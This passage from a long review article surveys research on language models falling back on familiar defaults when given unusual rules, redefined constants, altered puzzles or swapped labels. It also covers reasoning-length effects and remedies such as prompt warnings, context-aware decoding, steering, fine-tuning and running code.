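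A newer study, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), reports that small models override the usual meaning of labels 0% of the time. Its measure could only give zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and the two always differ. More usefully, the study also reports that 51.6% and 52.6% of answers on two sets of reviews matched the reversed labels, roughly what guessing would produce. The small models had stopped relying fully on the usual meaning but had not learned the reversal.

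Tests with swapped names in computer code gave less encouraging results. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, relied on Python letting programmers swap the names of two built-in functions. Normally `len` measures length and `print` displays output. After the line `len, print = print, len`, a program that displays the length of `x` must use `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`. They took 1,000 functions from public code, put a swap before each one, and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the original code and to the correctly changed code.

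Every model tested this way preferred the original code every time, so accuracy was zero at every size. But the wrong preference grew stronger with size in GPT-3 and in OPT, an open family from Meta, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. The correlation was only 0.01 for Google's FLAN-T5. It was −1.00 for OpenAI's Codex models, which specialize in code, but there were only two of them, and any two unequal points give a perfect correlation.

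In a separate test, chat models had to pick the correct program out of two. Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time, with the larger one ahead, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. All the models failed, but only some families got worse as they grew, so the study's title is too general.

### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the Redefine task to 19 newer models, 15 constants and a similar number of units of measurement. Some prompts gave a constant a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10 for π. Others gave it the value of another constant, such as replacing π with Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The questions had three levels: the first digit of π, a simple calculation such as π times 3, and a longer problem such as the Earth's surface area.

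An answer that would have been right before the change counted as "anchored", which is a default error. The table covers the six models with known sizes and the swaps between very different constants. Each figure is out of 15 answers, with one question per constant. The first column of figures gives correct answers to the longer problems with the usual values, and the others give default errors after the swap.

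| Model | Longer problem, usual values: correct | Simple calculation: default errors | Longer problem: default errors | Longer problem, multiple choice: default errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

On the longer problems, default errors increased with model size in both families when models wrote their own answers. On the simple calculations, they increased with size in the Mistral family but decreased in the Llama family. Differences of two or three answers out of 15 could easily be chance, but Mistral Large also gave the default answer to 10 of the 15 first-digit questions, so its errors were not limited to difficult problems.

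The longer problems are a doubtful test of overriding. Many of them do not name the redefined constant, so a model that gives the Earth's surface area as about 510 million square kilometres may have understood that redefining π does not change the Earth's size. To give this default answer, a model must also know the formula and the Earth's radius, which larger models are more likely to know. Across all 19 models, those that solved more of the longer problems with the usual values also gave more default answers after the hardest swaps, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.02 for the simple calculations.

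Refusals also made the smallest Llama model look better. When models wrote their own answers without examples in the prompt, refusals made up about 56% of its answers that were neither correct nor default, compared with 39% for the 70B model and 1% for the 405B model. Stringli and colleagues say in their abstract that performance degrades with size, but they also report that larger models gave more correct answers after redefinitions. Larger models also made more default errors, but they refused or failed in other ways less often. With redefined units, default errors again increased with size but were less common overall.

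### Rules as prose and rules as code

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are sentences made of word blocks on the board. WALL IS STOP makes walls solid, and if the player pushes the blocks around to read WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls instead. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, built 45 scenarios in which the rules conflict with ordinary associations, such as LAVA IS SAFE. For each one, they marked the move that the rules called for and the move that ordinary associations suggested. Their score is

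Δ*P* = *P*(move required by the rules) − *P*(move suggested by association).

If the way forward is to the right, over safe lava, and a model gives "right" a probability of 0.5 and the detour "up" 0.2, the score is 0.3. A negative score means the model favours the default. The researchers gave each model the rules once in plain English and once in a code-like form, with the rule written as an assignment such as `'Wall': 'You'`. The table shows the average scores.

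| Family | Parameters | Rules in prose | Rules as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

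In all three families, larger models did worse with prose and better with code. Xu and colleagues conclude that prose activates ordinary associations and code suppresses them. But with prose, Llama declined only slightly from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and even the largest Qwen model still favoured the correct move.

The small models' scores are harder to believe. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters has the highest score in the table, with prose input, but such a small model is unlikely to understand the game better than one with 32 billion. It may have favoured the right moves for some unrelated reason, such as a bias towards certain direction words. Scores for the same boards under ordinary rules would help to rule this out. Without them, part of the decline with size could be because larger models lack a bias that happened to favour the right moves.

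In complete games, however, the larger model won more often. Of 45 levels with rules that conflict with ordinary associations, Qwen2.5-7B won 1 and Qwen2.5-72B won 3 when they chose moves directly, and they won 5 and 24 when they wrote a program to solve the level. Winning also requires planning, which improves with size, so a larger model could win more often even if it defaults more strongly to the ordinary associations. Xu and colleagues cite the low scores of Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B in these games as confirmation of inverse scaling, but they report no results for smaller versions of those models.

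### Why the results conflict

Code can have strong defaults. Writing the prompt as code helped in *Baba Is You* but not with the swapped Python functions, probably because "wall" has no fixed meaning in a program, while `len` and `print` mean the same thing in almost every Python file. The prompt's format matters partly because it determines how strong the default is.

The number of examples matters too. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the default, and each reversed label provides independent evidence against it. If a small model gets a likelihood ratio of 1.1 from each example, 32 examples multiply to about 21, which is too little to overcome those odds. If a large model gets 1.5 from each, they multiply to over 400,000, which is far more than enough. A slightly better ability to learn from examples can produce a large advantage that wouldn't appear in Memo Trap, which gives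 a single instruction. This fits the PaLM results, where one example was enough to stop the decline on Redefine.

Post-training can make models better or worse at following such instructions. McKenzie and colleagues found steeper declines on Resisting Correction in models trained on human feedback or highly rated answers. But on another prize task, which asked models to break a repeating pattern of symbols, further-trained versions of GPT-3 were among the few large models that got anything right. Training on instructions may teach a model to correct users' spelling and take labels at their usual meaning, which helps with most requests but not with those that ask for the opposite. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model therefore mixes the effect of size with that of post-training.

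### Models of unknown size

Commercial developers seldom publish how large their models are, so researchers often guess the order from names and prices. On the altered riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which is presumably larger. The gap may reflect inverse scaling, or it may reflect differences in training data and post-training. The same problem affects the image-counting tests, where GPT-5 outscored older models in one study and two commercial models scored below open ones in the other.

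Tests of closed models can show that a failure persists in widely used products or that a new version has fixed it, but not that size was responsible. Developers of many closed models also don't reveal the probabilities of the models' answers, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues had to give chat models a different test. Developers can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with Codex. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text, with each model tested before and after post-training.

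## Whether step-by-step reasoning corrects the default

A model of any size can do more computation on a question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can lead it away from a default answer or commit it to one, and which of these happens depends a lot on how the model restates the problem at the start.

### How steps help and how they mislead

A classic puzzle begins with one pair of young rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs in successive months follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Jang and colleagues altered the puzzle by making the rabbits permanently infertile. In a shortened version, we could ask how many pairs there are in the sixth month if none die. The correct answer is 1, but the default is 8, the answer to the original puzzle.

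A model that answers immediately has to choose between 1 and 8 in a single prediction, and the familiar wording favours 8. A model that reasons in steps can first write "permanently infertile rabbits have no offspring" and then "there are no new pairs in the second month, so there is still one pair". These statements need no knowledge of the puzzle, and each becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. After several lines that end in "one pair", 1 is a much more probable answer than it was at the start.

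Reasoning steps can make the wrong answer more probable in the same way. Jang and colleagues describe a case in which a reasoning model's output dismissed the literal reading as "trivial" and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, which turns the problem back into the classic puzzle. From there, a model can correctly add 1 + 1, 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 3 + 5 to arrive at 8, so checking the additions would not reveal the mistake.

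Suppose a model restates the problem correctly with probability *r*, and then carries out each of *n* steps correctly with probability *s*. If it never recovers from a mistake, its accuracy is

*r* × *s<sup>n</sup>*.

With six steps and *s* = 0.98, accuracy is about 80% if *r* is 0.9, but only 35% if *r* is 0.4. In the second case, a model that answered directly and was right half the time would do better. These numbers are invented, and real models sometimes correct themselves, but as long as they don't, more reliable steps cannot raise accuracy above *r*.

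### Probability effects within the steps

The prior can also cause errors in individual steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words in shift ciphers. Without written steps, it got no words right for most shift sizes. When the prompt showed how to decode a word one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

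GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The number version also didn't require finding each letter's position in the alphabet, which may explain part of the difference.

Even with written steps, accuracy rose from 26% when the correct output was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw" to 70% when it was a common word such as "mariner". If errors on different letters were independent, these figures would correspond to about 82% and 95% accuracy per letter. Common words are probably easier because once the model has written "marine", r is a good guess even without decoding it, whereas nothing in "xcbrou" suggests the next letter.

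Task frequency also continued to matter. Accuracy generally fell as the shift got longer and rose again towards 25, since moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should have been the hardest because it is furthest from both ends. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorization with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. Their results show that rare answers are harder, but they don't show how often the wrong answers were common words.

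GPT-4 wrote these steps because the prompt asked for them. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early model trained specifically for long reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares it with older models on the same tasks, which makes the effect of this training easier to see.

o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including sorting in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Earlier models had done much worse on the rare version of at least some of these tasks.

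Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded improbable messages more accurately when the letters were shifted by 13 than by 12, though it decoded probable messages equally well with either shift.

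The probability of the answer mattered more. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model was also more accurate with probable answers on the other three tasks compared, including reversing a list of words.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it took. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. On the other three pairs of task versions, token use hardly differed. So the model seems to have sometimes made up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer, which could not have been seen from accuracy alone.

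McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining effect. The model may favour probable text while writing its steps, as GPT-4 did, or it may favour more plausible-looking lines of reasoning, which lead to a probable answer. The researchers could not tell which was responsible because they did not have access to the reasoning.

### Altered problems that reasoning models got wrong

Jang and colleagues tested problems that, unlike ciphers, resemble different, famous problems, so a model may be more likely to restate them as the famous versions. They had a language model propose five altered versions of each of 220 mathematics problems, 90 from a US school competition called the AIME and 130 from MATH500, a standard test set. After automatic and human checks, 84 of the 1,100 versions remained. They added 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones. In one, the solver must use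 a balance scale to find the heavier coin among 12, but the coins are described as identical.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six pairs of models. The first four rows each compare one model with its reasoning mode off and on. The last two each compare a model with a related one trained for reasoning.

| Model | Altered AIME: without reasoning | Altered AIME: with reasoning | Altered puzzles: without reasoning | Altered puzzles: with reasoning |
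|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 45.8 | 42.5 | 30.2 | 38.4 |

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, reasoning lowered accuracy on the AIME and MATH500 problems in every pair. But the AIME scores have margins of error of five to eight points either way, so only the two Qwen3 models clearly got worse on AIME. On the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly got worse, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed level, and QwQ-32B did better than the model without reasoning. The paper's title therefore fits some of these models much better than others. In the puzzle study by Malek and colleagues, the reasoning model o3 had the smallest drop of all ten models.

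On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B registered the altered condition in 96% of attempts with reasoning and 84% without, as judged by a language model. Among the attempts that registered it, however, accuracy was 38% with reasoning and 74% without. With reasoning, the model apparently registered the condition but then abandoned it. QwQ-32B registered the condition much more often than Qwen2.5-32B (98% against 73%) but was no more accurate once it had, so its higher score in the table came from registering the condition more often.

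Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

- In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a clear condition and may switch between them, as with the rabbits.
- In *input distrust*, it assumes a typo, a mistranslation or some other error by the user.
- In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

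The first two types are consistent with the model restating the problem incorrectly, but a model can also begin correctly and go wrong later. The researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with written solutions to the original and altered problems, and calculated the share of paragraphs closer in wording to the original solution. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share tended to grow as the reasoning continued. The two problems use mostly the same words, so similar wording doesn't prove that the model was solving the original one, but that overlap alone makes the increase over time hard to explain.

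If reasoning drifts towards the familiar solution, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. A short limit is therefore useful only if the user already knows that the problem is easier than it looks. By contrast, more reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems, where its accuracy rose from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at the highest.

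The mathematics results deserve some caution, because three of the six sample problems in the paper have faulty answers. One is to solve (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the smallest positive value of a fraction made from the digits 1 to 9 under certain conditions. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) meets the conditions and equals 1/84. The third is to find the least value of a sum that has no least value.

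A careful model would lose marks on such problems, so if reasoning makes models more careful, the errors could make reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Six samples are too few to estimate how common the errors are in the full set. The puzzles are better evidence because their answers are much simpler, although 80 questions based on ten puzzles provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated ones.

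### Longer reasoning about familiar-looking questions

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tests more directly whether the length of reasoning matters. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the task is to give the number of rooms, which is 1. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that a group of only 23 people gives this chance.

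Models often began by saying that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and then tried to apply its solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when prompted to reason for longer. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added unrelated mathematical puzzles to the question, which they explain made the paradox harder to recognize. Extra material would normally make a question harder, so the improvement is good evidence that recognizing the paradox had been causing errors. Some of the wrong answers may still be attempts to correct the question, since a user who describes the birthday paradox and asks about rooms may have meant to ask about people.

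In another test, the prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then added irrelevant statements about probability and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Because the researchers did not control length in this second comparison, confusion could have caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. These errors are also less relevant to defaults, because the irrelevant statements distracted the models without suggesting a well-known answer.

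Longer reasoning did little harm on standard arithmetic tests, or on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The harm therefore seems to depend on misleading content in the question, and it does not follow the same pattern as the effect of model size. Fascendini and colleagues tested models only without a reasoning mode, so we can't assume that reasoning would have made their altered riddles harder.

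### Elementary questions in late 2026

The best current models rarely get a simple question wrong on a single try, but they are less reliable when asked it repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of one seed question and three close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

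The stricter score counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978<sup>16</sup> is roughly 0.70. Its errors must be concentrated in a few families, which suggests specific weaknesses more than occasional slips.

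Most of these weaknesses are probably unrelated to defaults, because the exam covers elementary failures in general. For example, one question requires the model to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which has no usual answer. The most relevant categories, which make up 21 of the 136 families, test whether a model can follow instructions that require it to suppress its natural output and apply symbolic rules without regard to meaning.

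The choice of questions also makes failure look more common than it is in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the researchers kept only seed questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly.

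Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, while 58% of the questions (316 of 544) included an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which agrees with the gain of about four points in the image-counting study by Alzahrani and colleagues. This is likely because written steps can only use what the model has already taken from the picture. If the first step states that a three-legged chicken has two legs, careful arithmetic in later steps will not correct the count.

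## Prompting, decoding and training methods that weaken the default

Longer reasoning does not reliably remove a default, so researchers have also tried changing the prompt, how the model chooses each token, its internal activations and its training. Several of these methods greatly improve accuracy on questions with an unusual answer. Some also lower accuracy when the default is right, which matters because users often don't know in advance whether a case is unusual.

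### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is a written warning in the prompt. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to three tasks for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting letters and from 12.8% to 46.3% on forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on shift ciphers. The warning contains no instructions for doing the tasks, so the model could evidently already do them better than it first did. But the prior tends to lower accuracy on all three tasks, so these results don't show how the warning would affect accuracy on questions that require prior knowledge. Similar warnings improved accuracy much less on altered pictures and puzzles, perhaps because a model needs most of what it knows to solve those.

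Worked examples can help more, as they did for GPT-4 in base-8 addition. To write them, the user has to know that the rule is unusual and be able to apply it correctly. Examples can also fail when the answers themselves have a strong usual meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task where a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the start. With only examples in the prompt, the model struggled severely. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when combined with examples.

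Restating the rule before answering is sensible because it puts the rule into the text from which the model predicts its next tokens, but it is not sufficient. On altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B's reasoning nearly always noted the altered condition, but its final answer was usually still wrong. Xu and colleagues likewise report that models playing *Baba Is You* acknowledged a counterintuitive rule and then acted on the ordinary one.

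Malek and colleagues showed that rewording a familiar puzzle to disguise it also helps. About 75% of the versions a model wrote for them needed little or no correction. But they gave the model the solution along with the puzzle, which a user looking for the answer cannot do. The model could also put the familiar rule back when it rewords the puzzle.

### Subtracting the prior during decoding

Decoding is the step in which a model's logits become a choice of token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*, which runs the model twice for each token, once with the context (a document or an instruction) and once without it. The method then combines the two results:

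adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context.

Suppose that with the instruction, the default answer has a logit of 4 and the instructed answer 3, so the default is more likely. Without the instruction, the logits are 5 and 1. If α is 0.5, the default's adjusted logit is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and the instructed answer's is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.0. The instructed answer's probability rises from 27% to 62% if these are the only two possible answers. The instruction lowered the default's logit by 1 and raised the instructed answer's by 2, and the formula adds half of each change again. In this example, any α above 1/3 would make the instructed answer more likely than the default.

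Guidance in image generators uses the same formula, with *w* in place of α, and it too can only amplify a difference that the instruction already makes.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with α = 1 on models that are now old. They used Memo Trap, the task of giving a famous quotation a new ending, and NQ-Swap, a set of questions about documents in which a random name replaces the true answer. LLaMA-30B improved from 25.8% to 50.6% on Memo Trap, from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on unaltered documents. The largest FLAN-T5 model gained less on Memo Trap (82.0% to 88.7%) and lost three points on unaltered documents.

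Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, apply the formula to prompts that divide into a task description and some data. The second run leaves out the description. For example, the description might be to write the alphabet without the letter D, and the data "A B C". They treat the model's probabilities *p<sub>M</sub>* as a mixture of two parts, one that follows the whole prompt (*p<sub>C</sub>*) and one that only continues the local pattern (*p<sub>L</sub>*):

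*p<sub>M</sub>* ∝ *p<sub>C</sub>*<sup>γ</sup> × *p<sub>L</sub>*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

If γ is 1/3, the local pattern has twice the weight of the full prompt, and setting α to (1 − γ)/γ = 2 recovers *p<sub>C</sub>* exactly. In practice, γ is unknown and the run without the description only approximates *p<sub>L</sub>*. Setting α too high also amplifies noise in the logits.

The table shows the probability of a correct completion on three of their tasks, averaged over 11 models.

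| Task | Example | Ordinary decoding | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a pattern | End A, B, A, B, A with anything except B | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Redefining a word or symbol | Swap the meanings of "lawful" and "unlawful" | 57.1% | 73.0% |
| Changing a well-known sequence | Write the alphabet without D | 20.7% | 37.8% |

A fourth task, ignoring commands hidden in text, brings the total to 44 combinations of model and task, and the method improved 41 of them. The average gain across the individual results is about 15 points, half the 30 that Douglas and colleagues state in their text. The three failures were small, about four points or less. In two of them, the task description had an unusually large effect on the model's predictions, so there may have been no strong default to remove.

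Someone has to decide which part of the prompt to leave out of the second run. Douglas and colleagues also tried keeping the whole prompt in that run and adding an instruction to consider only the most recent text. This avoids dividing the prompt, but the average gain was under one point.

*Visual contrastive decoding* applies the same subtraction to pictures. It runs the model on the original picture and a noisy copy, then subtracts the copy's logits from the original's. The noise is supposed to hide the details while preserving the default answer. For a picture of a three-legged chicken, it would have to obscure the third leg but leave the chicken recognizable. Even then, if the model recognizes the chicken and never counts its legs, both runs will favour "two" about equally and the subtraction will change very little.

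### When the default was right

Subtracting the prior can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 6 both with and without the context, while a wrong answer has 5 with the context and 2 without it. If α is 0.5, the adjusted logits are 6.0 for the right answer and 6.5 for the wrong one. The wrong answer now ranks higher, although the right one had the higher logit in both runs, because the formula penalizes the right answer for being probable without the context.

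In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) report that a model correctly answered that Michael Gambon played Dumbledore after Richard Harris died. When they added a passage that also named Gambon, three contrastive methods changed the answer to Harris.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that such losses can be large. With α = 1, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions with a correct document fell from 60.4% to 21.9%. Accuracy also fell from 89.5% to 25.8% in a test where the document corrected something the model had wrong, which is the situation the method is meant for.

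Many errors involved the length of the answer, because the subtraction also affects the token that ends it. Qwen stopped too early, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming", while Llama 3 kept copying from the document. Jiang and colleagues scored answers by exact match, which counts a correct name followed by extra words as wrong. Shi and colleagues found gains with the same α, but the two studies used different models, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Using the method on every question is risky.

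Both 2026 papers propose ways to decide, token by token, when to intervene. Jiang and colleagues amplify the context when the model is more confident with it than without it, and otherwise move the prediction back towards the one made without context. Tao and Agrawal keep the prediction made without context if it is confident and nearly agrees with the one made with context. If not, they use ordinary decoding with the context when that is confident, and subtract the prior only in the remaining cases. These cases made up 1% to 2% of tokens, and leaving out the subtraction hardly changed the results in a small test. For questions about documents, choosing when to use the context therefore seems to matter more than amplifying it.

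These methods don't require the user to flag unusual cases, but they are not designed to make models follow unusual instructions. Jiang and colleagues count it as a success when a model reads that the capital of France is Lyon and still answers Paris. That is right if the document is mistaken, but it is a default error if the user has stipulated Lyon for a story, and the model's confidence doesn't show whether the user meant the statement as an instruction. On questions with a false document, their method raised the share of answers that kept the model's correct knowledge from 1.0–5.3% to 15.8–33.3%. If the same false statements had been deliberate instructions, this would have been an increase in default errors.

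These methods also need two runs per token, which roughly doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out. They need access to the model's logits too. For example, Tao and Agrawal could not apply their method to GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not provide its logits.

### Steering the network

*Steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs, and can be very effective when researchers know which direction to shift them. One such shift corrected most of the colour answers that had wrongly followed stored knowledge instead of the picture. Lietzow and colleagues got a similar effect by switching off a few attention heads, which changed most answers from the usual colour to the colour shown. But their prompts had asked for the usual colour, so these changes made right answers wrong. With these heads permanently off, a model would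 often be unable to say what colour strawberries usually are when shown a blue one. The user, or another part of the system, would therefore have to turn the steering on only when needed.

A steering direction that works for one kind of conflict may not work for another. Zhang and colleagues tried a published method that shifts a model's activations along a direction separating reliance on the prompt from reliance on recall. Accuracy fell from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms, and the other steering strengths they tried also lowered it. The direction came from research on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a country's capital. Counting letters involves no such contradiction, which may be why the direction didn't help there. A second method, which removes a direction linked to word frequency, raised accuracy on counting to 19.8% but lowered it on acronyms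 to 6.7%.

### Training on changed cases

Fine-tuning worked much better on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 2,000 to 8,000 examples and tested it only on answers that had not appeared in training. Accuracy reached 99.2% on ciphers and 97.5% on acronyms, but only 37.5% on counting. Training only the best single layer raised counting accuracy to 72.3%. The model also stopped favouring multiples of ten, and its accuracy instead fell as the lists grew longer, which suggests that training had weakened the default. However, the test covered new answers to familiar tasks, not new kinds of change.

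Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on counterfactual pairs from *Baba Is You*. Each pair shows the same map under contradictory rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so the map alone does not determine what a wall does. The model learned from about 600 examples to write a program describing the current rules, which a separate planner then used to find a solution.

On 45 levels with counterintuitive rules, the system won 75.6%, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only seven levels. It also did slightly better on levels with the usual rules (93.3% against 88.9%). Its success rate barely fell on unseen maps, from 76.4% to 74.3%, and was 72.4% on unseen combinations of rules. But all these tests come from one game, so they don't show that the training would help with base-9 addition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that contradictory pairs are easy to generate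 for puzzles but could be expensive to produce for more natural settings.

Yamin and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. It barely helped GPT-4o with contradictory premises, and similar training made Llama 3.1 8B worse at disregarding irrelevant ones. Their small models learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise named. Xu and colleagues trained on pairs of examples that differ only in the rule, which may leave less room for shortcuts, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same task. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also gives examples of fine-tuned models that ignored an explicitly changed rule and used the memorized one.

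*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* describes a more general kind of training, which replaces the usual labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and removes the instructions. The researchers used 22 labelled text datasets. Every 1,000 training steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

These models had not been trained on reversed labels. Their accuracy on them rose by 26.5 to 34.0 points but ended, on average, no more than slightly above chance. The models had largely stopped relying on the labels' usual meaning without consistently learning the reversed one. With ordinary labels and instructions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the largest model's rose from 82.2% to 84.4%. The training may therefore reduce ordinary accuracy mainly in small models.

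### Running code

A program applies a rule the same way every time, so a default can affect the result only when the model writes the program or reads its output. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, a Python program can convert them to base 10, which gives 25 and 56, and add them to get 81. It must then convert 81 back to base 9, which gives 100. If the model's program omits this last step, the answer will be 81, which is wrong but is not the default base-10 answer of 89.

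In *Baba Is You*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each won 13.3% of the levels with counterintuitive rules when they chose moves directly and 31.1% when they wrote a program to solve the level. Writing programs also raised Gemini's score on levels with the usual rules, from 62.2% to 71.1%. The remaining 40-point gap between Gemini's scores on the two kinds of level suggests that defaults still affected its programs. People also did worse on the counterintuitive levels, but their scores fell much less, from 95.6% to 82.2%.

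Xu and colleagues also ran TheoryCoder, a system in which GPT-4o writes a program describing the game's rules, runs it and revises it. This testing and correction helped TheoryCoder win 53.3% of the counterintuitive levels, compared with 13.3% when GPT-4o had a single attempt, though TheoryCoder also generated about two and a half times as much text.

If the system always runs code for tasks of this kind, the user doesn't need to flag the unusual rule, but the system still needs a way to detect a wrong program. In a game, a program that treats a passable wall as solid will make false predictions about the next move, so playing the game exposes the mistake. A program that adds 27 and 62 in base 10 instead of base 9 runs without an error, so a test would expose the mistake only if it included a base-9 sum with a known answer.

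## Unusual but legitimate directions in practical use

A model's defaults can override practical requests, such as writing code without comments, sorting abusive posts by a company's own definition, or writing an essay without dashes. The same can happen in tasks few people need, such as adding in base 9 or counting a chicken's legs in an edited image. Most studies of the practical requests measure only whether the model complied, so they can't always show that a default caused the failure.

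### Instructions that reverse a model's habits

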